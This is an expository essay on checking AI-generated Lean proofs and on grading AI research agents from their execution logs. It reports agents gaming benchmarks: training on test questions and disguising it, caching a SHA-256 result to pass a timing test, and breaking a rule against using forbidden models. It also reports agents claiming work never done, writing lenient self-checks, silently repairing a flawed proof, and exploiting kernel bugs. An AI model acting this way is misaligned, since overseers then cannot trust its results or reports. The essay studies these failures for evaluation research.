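In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard lists four questions that people still need to ask about any Lean code, especially code written by AI. Does the statement in Lean mean the same as the one in ordinary language? Does the code compile? Is the theorem it proves really the stated one? And does the proof depend on a kernel bug?

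His example for the first question is a line of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

In words, if *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* does not equal *cⁿ*. The real theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the line is false. It still compiles, because Lean lets people write false statements, but no valid proof of it exists.

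Anyone who tried to prove this version would eventually discover the mistake. Making a statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the code required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3. No number meets that condition, so the statement would be trivially true, and the kernel would correctly accept a very short proof of it. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, makes the general point that Lean can show that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement someone intended.

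This matters for the results on open problems that OpenAI released in October 2026. The release consisted of 722 papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay by the mathematician Benjamin Friedman, describes the implicit argument as being that a result is true so long as the paper's statement matches the one in Lean. Often there was nothing to match. Buzzard reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. (His figures don't quite agree, since 45% of 722 is about 325.)

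Paper 194, for example, announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers even that impressive, and notes that OpenAI never claimed the code covered everything. He has the impression that the company published before finishing some of the formalisations. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code, which is some evidence that the code is worth having.

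### Thousands of lines of definitions

Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line because it needs only whole numbers and powers. Stating the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, requires defining every group on the list. When the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification, the file containing the statement drew on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, about 5,600 of which hold the definitions that give the statement its meaning. The Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently takes over 10,000 lines to state because Lean's main library, Mathlib, lacks some of the concepts.

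Reading 5,600 lines is far less work than reading 250,000, but someone has to do it. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional entries on the list. He says the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes. If a faulty definition left a real group off the list, the classification would be false and nobody could prove it. But if a definition were so broad that it covered every group, the theorem would be trivial, and the proof would not reveal the mistake.

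Mathematicians can often do this reading for their own work. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check confidently that his research papers were formalised correctly, once AI could write the code. However, he had written the papers, so he already knew what the statements should mean.

Relying on AI to check that Lean translations are faithful has failed at least once, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) describe in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. It had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. One Lean user examined a book for which Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements, and found that none of those formalisations were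 accurate, even though the code compiled.

### Code that compiles without proving the theorem

Lean checks a proof when someone compiles the code, which may take a very large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough.

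Code can also compile without proving "the theorem as stated", a phrase from Buzzard's third question, as quoted in Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, which is useful in a draft. An author can also add axioms, and could even assume the theorem itself. Rute (2025), in a discussion among Lean users, accepts that an axiom may sometimes stand in for an earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but says that each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust. He also warns of contradictory assumptions placed just before a theorem, which would make it easy to prove but worthless, because anything follows from a contradiction.

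How much checking a proof needs depends on who wrote it. The Lean Language Reference separates honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead. It puts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group and recommends checking them with a program called Comparator. A person writes a short file that states the theorem, with `sorry` where the proof should be, and lists the axioms the proof may use (three in an example on Reservoir, Lean's site for shared packages). Comparator then checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement from those axioms. The person has to read the short file and the definitions behind it, but can ignore the rest of the submission.

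### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

According to the Collatz conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Six, for example, leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The disproof was wrong, even though it contained no `sorry` and the kernel accepted it.

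According to de Moura, the kernel failed to check part of an unusual kind of definition. A meaningless expression in that part could lead to a contradiction, and so to a proof of anything. Nanoda, an independently written kernel, did check that part. But the week-old version that also accepted the disproof had a different bug, and the proof contained an expression that got past both kernels. The Lean team pushed a fix one hour after receiving a small example of the bug, and nanoda's bug had been fixed the week before. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A second kernel protects better against honest mistakes than against a system that can search for a proof both kernels wrongly accept.

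In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) was sceptical of second kernels in general. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and he said that storing proofs for them to check was like towing a spare car that also breaks down. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI cybersecurity system had found several other mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them.

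By October, Lean came with four additional kernels, which de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision and proved that it never accepts a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so the two aren't fully independent, and a compiler bug could still cause problems. But a single command now runs a proof through all the kernels, so an error would have to get past every one. De Moura warns that this approach doesn't yet scale to the billion-line libraries some users are proposing.

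### A correct Lean proof beside a wrong one in English

A paper with Lean code contains two proofs, one in ordinary language and one in Lean, and the kernel checks only the one in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues show that the two can differ. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. Their proof wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression is 1. The right factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), which is clearly never negative in that range. The model used the right one without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the code. Someone who saw only that the code had compiled might conclude that the proof in English was sound.

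This happens because of how AI systems usually translate written proofs into Lean, a process called autoformalisation. The system drafts Lean code using the written proof as a guide, runs Lean, and revises the code until it compiles. Nothing in this loop tests whether the code follows the written argument, so the translation is judged only by its result. If the written proof has an error, a faithful translation will not compile, and the system has to find a different argument.

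Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches between the paper and Lean versions of a much more important proof. OpenAI had announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time, and it published a paper and a Lean proof. Whether such blow-up can occur was one of the Millennium Prize Problems. One lemma in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a certain function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in Lean requires *m* + 5, so it is weaker than the lemma.

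The extra derivative comes from a different argument. Both versions sum terms over all pairs of whole numbers, but the terms shrink like the inverse cube of the pair's size in the paper and like the inverse fourth power in Lean. Both sums are finite, because in two dimensions a sum converges if its terms shrink faster than the inverse square by a fixed power. The paper's stronger bound may well be correct, but these Lean theorems don't establish it. In a second example, an estimate involving the fluid's pressure, both the bound and the method of proof differ.

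Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code shows that the theorem is true, but they take no position on whether the written proof is correct. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, also see little doubt about the Navier–Stokes result, though they find most of the written proof incomprehensible. They add that many of the paired proofs in OpenAI's October release differ in subtle or significant ways. A mathematician can rely on the Lean code when citing a main theorem that it matches, but a lemma borrowed from the paper may never have been checked in Lean.

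### Why no translator can be right every time

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their example is a textbook that defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and states that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial, but it makes sense only if *n* exists.

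Suppose the equation is *x* + *y* = *n*. This always has a solution, *x* = *n* and *y* = 0, so there is no smallest *n* without one. No number meets the textbook's definition, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark. But Lean's usual function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses it sets *n* to 0 and *r* to 1, so the remark becomes 4 = 4 and compiles even though the original text made no sense.

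Here a person can easily see that *n* doesn't exist. But for equations with enough unknowns, no program can decide in every case whether such an *n* exists. This is even harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop running, and no program can always do that either. So no translator can always determine whether to translate or refuse.

This limit applies to a perfect translator, and we can infer little from it about how often a good one will fail on ordinary papers. An author rarely defines a number without knowing whether it exists, and a translator could flag the cases it can't settle. People have no general method for deciding those cases either. The Navier–Stokes examples are better evidence of a practical problem, because undecidable equations didn't cause the mismatches there.

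Researchers are trying to make the translation easier to check. *LeanSide* (2026) lists several existing measures, including whether the formal steps resemble the written ones, whether they depend on one another in the same way, and whether a system avoids silently repairing an invalid step. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) presents a method for Euclidean geometry that divides a written proof into segments and formalises each one separately, instead of searching for any proof of the whole theorem. If the argument has a gap, a faithful translation should fail at that point, which shows the author where to look. In the polynomial example, it would have failed at the wrong factorisation.

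### Training on Lean's error messages

Lean can also grade the steps of a proof during training. It reports which tactics fail, so developers don't need step labels or a process reward model.

In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) turned these reports into rewards. If the whole proof passes, every tactic scores 1. If it fails, the tactics before the first error get one fixed score, and the failing tactic and all later ones get another. If the third of five tactics fails, the last two also count as errors, even if Lean found nothing wrong with them, because the model wrote them to continue a broken argument. Training combines these scores with the usual reward for a complete proof. The tactic scores should help most when every attempt at a problem fails, because they still separate valid openings from broken ones.

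The gains were modest. With 64 attempts per problem, the 7-billion-parameter model STP-Lean improved from 56.7% to 59.2% on MiniF2F, a set of mostly competition problems. On ProofNet, which uses undergraduate textbook problems, it stayed at about 19% with 64 attempts but rose from 17.2% to 18.6% with 32. Kim and Yun report that scoring the tactics beat rewarding complete proofs alone in most settings.

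A tactic that Lean accepts is valid but may still be useless, since a proof attempt can take many correct steps without getting closer to the goal. If the statement given to the model is wrong, training will reward the model for proving the wrong thing, even if Lean checks every step.

### The questions that Lean leaves open

Formal checking lets an evaluator examine the statement instead of the steps, but it doesn't measure how much work the search took. Proofs and Prompts reports OpenAI's claim that its models worked for an average of three hours on each of the October results. Lean would have accepted the same proofs however long they took to find.

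A machine-checked proof doesn't provide understanding. Mathematicians already had a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that they trusted, so Avigad and colleagues think the value of formalising it lies in what people can learn from the code or build with it. They expect Anthropic's 13 million lines to have little lasting value, and Buzzard is continuing with his own formalisation of a more modern proof.

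## Grading research agents from their execution records

Lean's kernel can check a proof using only what is written in it. Empirical research has no equivalent, because the facts needed to check a result are mostly outside the paper. Suppose an agent reports that its new training method beat the old one by two points. Checking that claim requires knowing whether the agent ran both methods, gave them the same data, and compared them once or twenty times.

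A human research project usually leaves a paper showing the path that worked, as Shi and colleagues point out, but an agent's execution record contains every command it ran and every result it read.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* shows what a paper can leave out. The team gave a made-up classification task to two systems that write whole research papers, and secretly flipped some of the labels. If 30% of the test labels are wrong, even a perfect method should score only about 70%. One run reported 71%, but its paper didn't mention that the system had tested on only part of the data, which the team could see in the code. The paper from another run didn't mention that the system had invented its own dataset to save time.

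The team then asked a language model to look for four kinds of flaw: badly chosen benchmarks, leaked test data, misused metrics and selective reporting. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. The team recommends that journals require logs and code for AI-generated research.

Some flaws show up only across many runs, so even a full record of one run can fail to reveal them. When the team asked one of the systems to choose four of 20 datasets, it chose the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The list was in a new random order each time, so any single choice could have looked reasonable.

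### Four principles for reading logs

A long log contains so much that an evaluator who asks only whether the agent cheated, or why it failed, may reach a different answer on each reading. Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for reading logs in a more disciplined way.

The evaluator first chooses a question to answer, such as whether a score reflects real ability, whether that ability would carry over to practical use, or whether the agent did anything dangerous. This choice determines which errors matter. Someone checking whether a coding agent ever deletes a database needs a search that misses almost nothing, and can remove the false alarms by hand because there will be few cases. Someone claiming that a certain habit makes agents more successful has to keep both misses and false alarms low.

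The next principle is to confirm that the log contains the information needed to answer the question, such as the agent's instructions for a question about rule-breaking or each task's outcome for a question about success.

The evaluator then writes a rubric that turns the broad question into specific conditions, and compares the resulting labels with human judgments, preferably on logs not used to write the rubric. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why this takes work with a model that did unexpectedly badly on 40 cybersecurity challenges. Some of its logs showed it declining key steps as "too dangerous". A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many different words.

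The last principle is to relate the labels to the outcomes, starting with how common the behaviour is among successes and among failures. If nearly all the cheating happened in failed runs, it hardly inflated the score. An evaluator can then compare success rates with and without the behaviour. Suppose agents that write their own tests succeed 60% of the time and the rest succeed 30% of the time. The tests may not be the cause of the difference, since agents might write them mainly on easy tasks.

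### Half the tasks were faulty

Kirgis and colleagues tried their method on τ-Bench Airline, a test of customer service agents. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow a written policy. The method would work the same way on a research log.

The usual measure on this test is the chance that an agent succeeds on a task in all five attempts, so an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task scores only 33%. Thirteen agents averaged 20.8%.

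The team first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks on which the more capable agents did worse. Either pattern can point to a faulty answer key, since an agent that follows the policy will fail if the key violates it. LLM judges then read the log, the agent's submission and the key, without seeing the grade, and decided whether the submission should have passed. Finally, the team checked each task by hand.

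The team found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When the team removed all 25, the average score rose to 40.0%.

The agents averaged 20.8% on the whole test and 40.0% without the faulty half, so they must have averaged only 1.6% on the faulty tasks. Discarding some of the failed tasks would raise the average even if those tasks were sound, so the result depends on the accuracy of the hand checks. Kirgis and colleagues later learned that another team had already found many of the same faults, which gives the checks some independent support.

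The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the customer presses the agent to break the policy, for example by granting a refund. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same overall score, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often, which would matter to an airline choosing between them.

### Linking claims to experiments

Kirgis and colleagues' method needs a new rubric for each question, whereas Shi and colleagues' Open-Endedness Bench applies the same procedure to any research log, without using an answer key or the final score.

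A program first converts the log into a standard format and labels each step by whether it acted on the system under study, changed the agent's own files, or submitted a result. An LLM judge then reads the steps five at a time and writes "cards", which are short notes sorted by type. A card records either something the agent stated, such as a belief, a prediction or an untested assumption, or something it did, such as testing an expectation or revising earlier work after a bad result. Every card must include a quotation that the program can find in the step it describes, so an agent can't get credit for a prediction it only later claims to have made.

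The judge next answers closed questions about how the cards relate, such as whether two statements mean the same thing or whether an experiment tests a particular prediction. A program uses the answers to build a graph that links statements to actions. Suppose an agent writes that a lower learning rate should stop its training from becoming unstable. That prediction starts with the label "untested". If the agent trains a model at the lower rate, the result can change the label to "supported" or "contradicted". If the agent never runs the experiment but later writes that the lower rate worked, the prediction stays untested, because only the result of an action can change its label.

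Most of the scores are the share of opportunities in the record that the agent took. Each experiment, for example, is an opportunity to read the result and draw a conclusion. In one run, the agent did this for 30 of 62 experiments. Of its 59 checks, 33 changed the status of a claim it had made. The run's score for experiments is the average of these two shares, 0.52.

In the same run, the evidence contradicted three of the agent's ideas, and the agent repaired or explained all three. It still gets no score for revising its ideas, because the program requires at least five opportunities to do so. A run in which nothing went wrong also gets no score, which is better than a zero because the agent had no mistakes to fix.

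Reward hacking has a different formula. If the judge finds *k* separate instances of it, the score is 1/(1 + *k*), so a clean run gets 1, one instance gives 0.5 and three give 0.25. Dividing the instances by the number of actions would barely lower the score of a long run, since one instance among 2,000 actions would leave it at 0.9995. The drawback is that a single false alarm cuts a clean run's score in half.

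The bench gives separate scores for evidence, experiments, revision and reward hacking, and never combines them. *TRACE* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead combines its scores for agents that answer questions by searching for information. It multiplies correctness (1 or 0) by efficiency and by reasoning quality, each raised to a chosen power, so a careful investigation that ends in a wrong answer scores zero. The efficiency measure also depends on the right answer, because it counts a finding as informative only if it resembles that answer more than anything the agent found earlier. A search that correctly rules out a rival explanation could therefore count as uninformative.

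### Most claimed improvements weren't real

Shi and colleagues scored 119 existing runs on 12 tasks from three benchmarks. Eight runs came from a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 20 came from Chip-Bench, where agents improve a hardware design. The other 91 came from *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), which gives an agent ten hours on one GPU to train a base model, which hasn't yet learned to follow instructions, to do well on a particular test.

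In the speed contest, only 16% of the experiments that agents called improvements beat the best earlier result in the run, compared with 29% on Chip-Bench. These figures come from 460 experiments on the two smaller benchmarks, which logged the true result of each experiment, so they don't cover most of the 119 runs. The standard is also fairly strict, because an agent could correctly call a result better than its previous attempt even if it didn't beat its best.

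In the speed contest, the agents' verdicts were at least somewhat informative, since only 1% of the results they called no improvement were improvements. The main problem was noise. Repeating a run with the same settings changed the result more than most changes of settings did, so an agent could easily mistake a lucky run for progress. On Chip-Bench, the verdicts were almost uninformative. Experiments that agents called improvements beat the earlier best 29% of the time, compared with 31% for those they gave no verdict on.

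The mistakes also affected later work. In the speed contest, 60% of follow-up experiments built on an improvement that wasn't real. A final score can't show this, because an agent can waste most of its time on such experiments and still find one good result.

On nine of ten tasks, the best run tested more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did, while the number of steps in a run had almost no relation to its rank. This doesn't show that late exploration causes success, but the pattern also appeared when the same model attempted a task twice. In 11 of 16 such pairs, the higher-scoring run had tested more new ideas late.

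### Thirteen extra accusations

PostTrainBench forbids agents to train on the test questions or to submit a different model from the one they received. Rank and colleagues used an LLM judge to check each run's code and data for violations. A run that breaks the rules gets the untrained model's score.

Some violations were blatant. One agent loaded all 448 questions of a science test, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that this was to overfit to the test. Others were better disguised. Claude Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from a test and added "_custom" to the function names. It had the highest average score and the most flags of any agent, 12 in 84 runs.

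The records can also help explain why an agent broke a rule. After about two and a half hours, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models. After about seven hours and several failed attempts, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the model could see. If so, reminding the agent of the rule might have prevented the violation.

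Shi and colleagues tested their own detector against the benchmark's rulings, which it hadn't seen. It flagged 10 of the 11 runs that the auditors had ruled to be cheating. The record of the run it missed didn't include the script that prepared the training data. But the detector flagged 23 of the 91 runs in all, so 13 of its flags had no matching ruling.

| Test the agent trained for | Runs flagged by Shi and colleagues | Runs the auditors ruled cheating |
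|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 10 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 3 of 12 | 0 of 11 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| GPQA (science) | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Arena-Hard (writing) | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

One explanation is that Shi and colleagues look for more kinds of misconduct. The auditors ruled only on the presence of test questions in the training data and the use of forbidden models. Shi and colleagues' rules also cover picking a seed by its score, which was the usual method of the GPT models they caught.

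This probably explains only part of the gap. Shi and colleagues classified 36 instances of hacking by six models. At least 26 involved writing training data from test questions, typically by checking which questions the model got wrong and writing examples to cover them, which leaves at most ten of other kinds. One run can contain several instances, so these totals can't show how many of the 13 extra runs are due to the wider rules.

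The two sets of graders may also have applied the same rule differently. Writing new examples aimed at failed test questions is less clear-cut than copying the questions. Rank and colleagues listed it as a form of contamination, but another auditor could reasonably let a mild case pass.

Some of the extra flags may be wrong. Ten or eleven of the 13 came from tests other than BFCL, and on those tests the published rates work out to exactly one instance per flagged run. A single mistaken verdict, meaning at least two wrong votes out of three on one question, could have produced any one of those flags. The auditors' rulings aren't certain either, since Rank and colleagues say their LLM judge may have produced both false alarms and misses. It is sensible to treat a flag as a reason to inspect the run. Each flag comes with a quotation from the record, so a person can check all 13 without reading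 the full logs.

Some agents may also have used BFCL's test questions by accident. The portion of its public dataset labelled "train" actually contains these questions, and Rank and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice. A score based on those questions is worthless whether or not the agent knew, but an honest mistake is much weaker evidence that the agent will cheat elsewhere.

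### Process measures built from scores

*Beyond Final Scores* avoids LLM judges in its main measures. In its evaluation, AutoResearchEval, seven models each made three attempts at 36 tasks. Each task starts with a program that works but is deliberately poor, and the agent has between two and 12 hours to improve it. An automatic verifier scores the program on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper uses the scores of the versions the agent saved along the way.

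The team calculates three measures from these scores. Solution framing rewards an agent for reaching a high score early. Execution reflects how often a saved version runs and gives correct results, with a deduction for failed builds. Feedback control combines how much of its best score the agent keeps until the end with how well it recovers when a change makes things worse.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly the same average score (0.663 and 0.652) and identical scores for solution framing. GPT-5.5 scored higher on execution (0.958 to 0.889), while Gemini scored higher on feedback control (0.920 to 0.858). A developer who looked only at the final scores might give both models the same extra training.

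Gemini seems to have led in feedback control because it found most of its solution in the first round and then changed little. It averaged only 2.5 scored rounds per run, compared with ten for GPT-5.5, so it had few chances to make things worse. Its lead doesn't mean that it responds better to setbacks, since GPT-5.5 scored 61% on the recovery part of the measure and Gemini scored 32%.

DeepSeek V4 Pro had a different weakness. It kept only 80% of its best score on average, because it found good solutions and then replaced them with worse ones. A fairly simple remedy is to tell the agent to restore its best version before it finishes. The team included that instruction in an improved set of rules for another model, LongCat-2.0, and LongCat-2.0's average score rose by 0.12 on the three tasks used to develop the rules. The set also included other changes, so the instruction may account for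 only part of the gain.

All three measures are computed from the verifier's scores during the run, so they don't test whether the agent's reasoning was sound. They are closer to grading the result many times instead of once. This makes them easy to reproduce, but they need a task with an automatic score, and any flaw in that score affects them too.

In a separate experiment, Gemini wrote down lessons from one task and applied them to another, which was to speed up a standard calculation called SHA-256. It did the calculation during the warm-up and returned the stored answer during the timed test. Its best score rose by 0.62, although the calculation was no faster. This would probably have scored highly on the three measures, counting as an effective idea that ran correctly and lasted to the end.

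The measures also don't show whether an idea is new. To find out, the team had a language model classify the best solution from each model on each task, then reviewed the promising ones by hand. Only three of the 252 solutions used a novel approach.

### Research with no answer key

An open research problem has no known answer and often no score to improve. *Into the Unknown* asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and say what a good one would have to achieve. Nine agents then attempted each follow-up and submitted a paper with its code and logs.

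A judge model checked whether the work was honest, complete, and up to the scientist's standard. None of the 135 submissions met the scientist's standard, and 114 failed the honesty check. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the logs, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had never done. Most of these problems would be hard to spot from the paper alone.

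The main grading is strict, since a submission fails if it misses one item out of many, and a mismatch between paper and code can be a mistake rather than a lie. GPT-6 Astra passed 98% of the individual honesty items, but only 11 of its 15 papers passed outright. Strictness doesn't explain the whole result, though, because six of the nine agents still had no paper that passed the honesty check when the team lowered the bar to 90% of the items.

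The team read 64 of the logs by hand to find out what had gone wrong. In 58, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched them. It then wrote a checker that took its list of experiments from that same program, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete. The agent relied on this incorrect report in later reviews.

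Another common problem, in 34 of the logs, was that the agent recognised a shortfall and wrote the paper anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported as a limitation that its method had missed its target and done worse than the baseline on three test materials. This failed the task because the scientist had asked for a method that worked, though the report was honest and a negative result can be worth publishing in ordinary science.

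Epoch AI grades research and office work by hand, using tasks from its own staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe tasks such as graphic design and planning a research project, which they grade by the standards they expect of human colleagues. In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%.

Their successors' scores were further apart. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65% while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. An index can miss such differences if its benchmarks mostly use work that is easy to grade automatically. None of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any task. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first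 attempt and struggle to pick out the key findings.

### Errors, silences and costs

An LLM judge grading from logs can make the same kinds of mistakes as the agent it grades. Kirgis and colleagues argue that an unreliable agent can still be a competent grader, because looking for one specific behaviour is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. Their argument is convincing when the evidence is explicit, such as a line of code that loads the test questions, but less so when the agent left something out. For example, a judge would have to compare the launched runs with a plan from much earlier in the log to catch Claude Fable 5's four missing experiments.

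Repeating the judgment helps only with random errors. When Shi and colleagues scored the same record twice, the scores typically differed by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.08 when they switched to a different judge model. The scores are fairly stable, but different judges can make the same mistake. In *Into the Unknown*, the judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also the best-scoring agent. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so Astra may have scored its own papers too high. Any such bias didn't change the main result, since Astra's own papers all failed too.

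Logs also leave out any reasoning that the agent didn't write down, which can unfairly lower the scores of models that write little. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score of six models for backing its beliefs with evidence, 0.78, but by far the lowest for its experiments, 0.08. Shi and colleagues explain that models that don't record their reasoning score low on experiments because an experiment gets credit only if it bears on something the agent wrote. They can't tell whether a model didn't reason or just didn't write its reasoning down. Opus 5's low score therefore doesn't establish that it runs worse experiments than GPT-5.5, which scored 0.51.

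A controlled rerun can reveal some of what a log leaves out. To test whether agents used what they had learned, *Beyond Final Scores* stopped runs near the midpoint and continued each one twice, once normally and once from the same program but with the agent's memory, notes and code comments erased. For six of the seven models, the next version was better on average when the agent kept its experience, by 0.04 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.15 for LongCat-2.0. The comparison doesn't depend on how much the agent writes about its reasons.

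Requiring agents to explain themselves more fully would make their logs easier to grade, but it might also encourage empty explanations. Shi and colleagues try to prevent this by giving no credit for a statement unless the agent did something to test it. An agent could still learn to make trivial predictions and confirm them. None of the agents in their study knew how the scoring worked, so nobody yet knows how well it would work on an agent that did.

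Reading logs also costs money that could pay for more runs or more tasks. Kirgis and colleagues think an evaluator usually learns more from reading a few logs closely than from extra runs. Grading can also take little time compared with the research itself. The agents in *Into the Unknown* took 1,943 hours to produce their submissions, and grading them took 63 hours, about 3% as long. Shi and colleagues' method needed a median of 652 calls to the judge model for each run. They consider that reasonable for evaluating a finished run but too expensive as a training reward.

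## Counting the cost of reaching a result

An execution record shows what the agent did and how much computing, money and time the run used. An evaluator who compares systems by the resources they use has to decide which of these to count, and whether to include failed attempts and the work of checking them.

### Many cheap attempts or a few good ones

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one succeeds, called pass@*k*, is

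pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, someone who keeps trying until one succeeds needs 1/*p* attempts on average. If each attempt costs *c*, the expected cost per success is *c*/*p*.

System A succeeds half the time and costs $10 a try. System B succeeds one time in twenty and costs $0.50 a try. With $30 to spend, a user can run A three times, for an 88% chance of at least one success, or B sixty times, for a 95% chance. B also has the lower expected cost per success, $10 compared with $20. If a free and perfect verifier picks out the successes, B is the better choice despite its lower success rate per try.

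Now suppose a person has to check each attempt, and each check costs $20. A success with A then takes two attempts at $30 each, or $60. A success with B takes twenty attempts at $20.50 each, or $410, and nearly all of that pays for checking failed attempts. B is cheaper only if a check costs less than about 56 cents. Search efficiency therefore matters most where checking is expensive.

Verifier mistakes are also a bigger problem for B. If a free check accepts every success but also 1% of failures, about 1% of A's accepted results are wrong, compared with 16% of B's. Generating cheap attempts in bulk works well with a proof checker but much less well with an LLM judge.

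Both formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. A success rate of one in twenty could instead mean that the system always solves 5% of problems and never solves the rest, so sixty attempts are no better than one. Measuring pass@*k* by attempting each problem repeatedly is safer than calculating it from an average. *Beyond Final Scores* did something similar for research agents, reporting average and best scores over three attempts alongside mean costs of $3.90 to $89.90 per task.

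### From days of proof search to $3 a problem

A system that searches for a Lean proof can check each step very reliably with almost no compute. It tries a tactic, Lean returns the goals that remain, and the system chooses its next tactic. If ten tactics look plausible at every step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of twenty tactics, far too many to try. If only two look plausible, there are about a million. Most of the reduction in search comes from learning which tactics are worth trying.

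AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, used a neural network to suggest tactics and to estimate how much of the proof remained. For the hardest problems, it also generated many variants and trained on them before returning to the original. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, but needed up to three days for a single problem, while contestants get nine hours for all six.

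Proofs and Prompts cites an average of three hours per result for OpenAI's October 2026 release. This doesn't show how much computation each result took, since one agent or hundreds may have been working at once. The average may also leave out failures. If the model had spent three hours on each of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it, the total would be about 32 hours for each of the 372 problems with a released result.

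Chandra and colleagues published each agent's total bill for the physics problems in *TheoPhysEval*, including the problems it failed to solve. GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $2.33 a problem. The table divides each bill by the number of correct answers, then adds a hypothetical $20 for checking each answer.

| Agent | Problems solved (of 50) | Cost per problem | Cost per correct answer | With a $20 check of each answer |
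|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $2.33 | $2.37 | $22.78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $4.81 | $5.23 | $26.97 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $1.90 | $2.79 | $32.21 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | $0.75 | $1.39 | $38.42 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | $6.23 | $14.84 | $62.46 |

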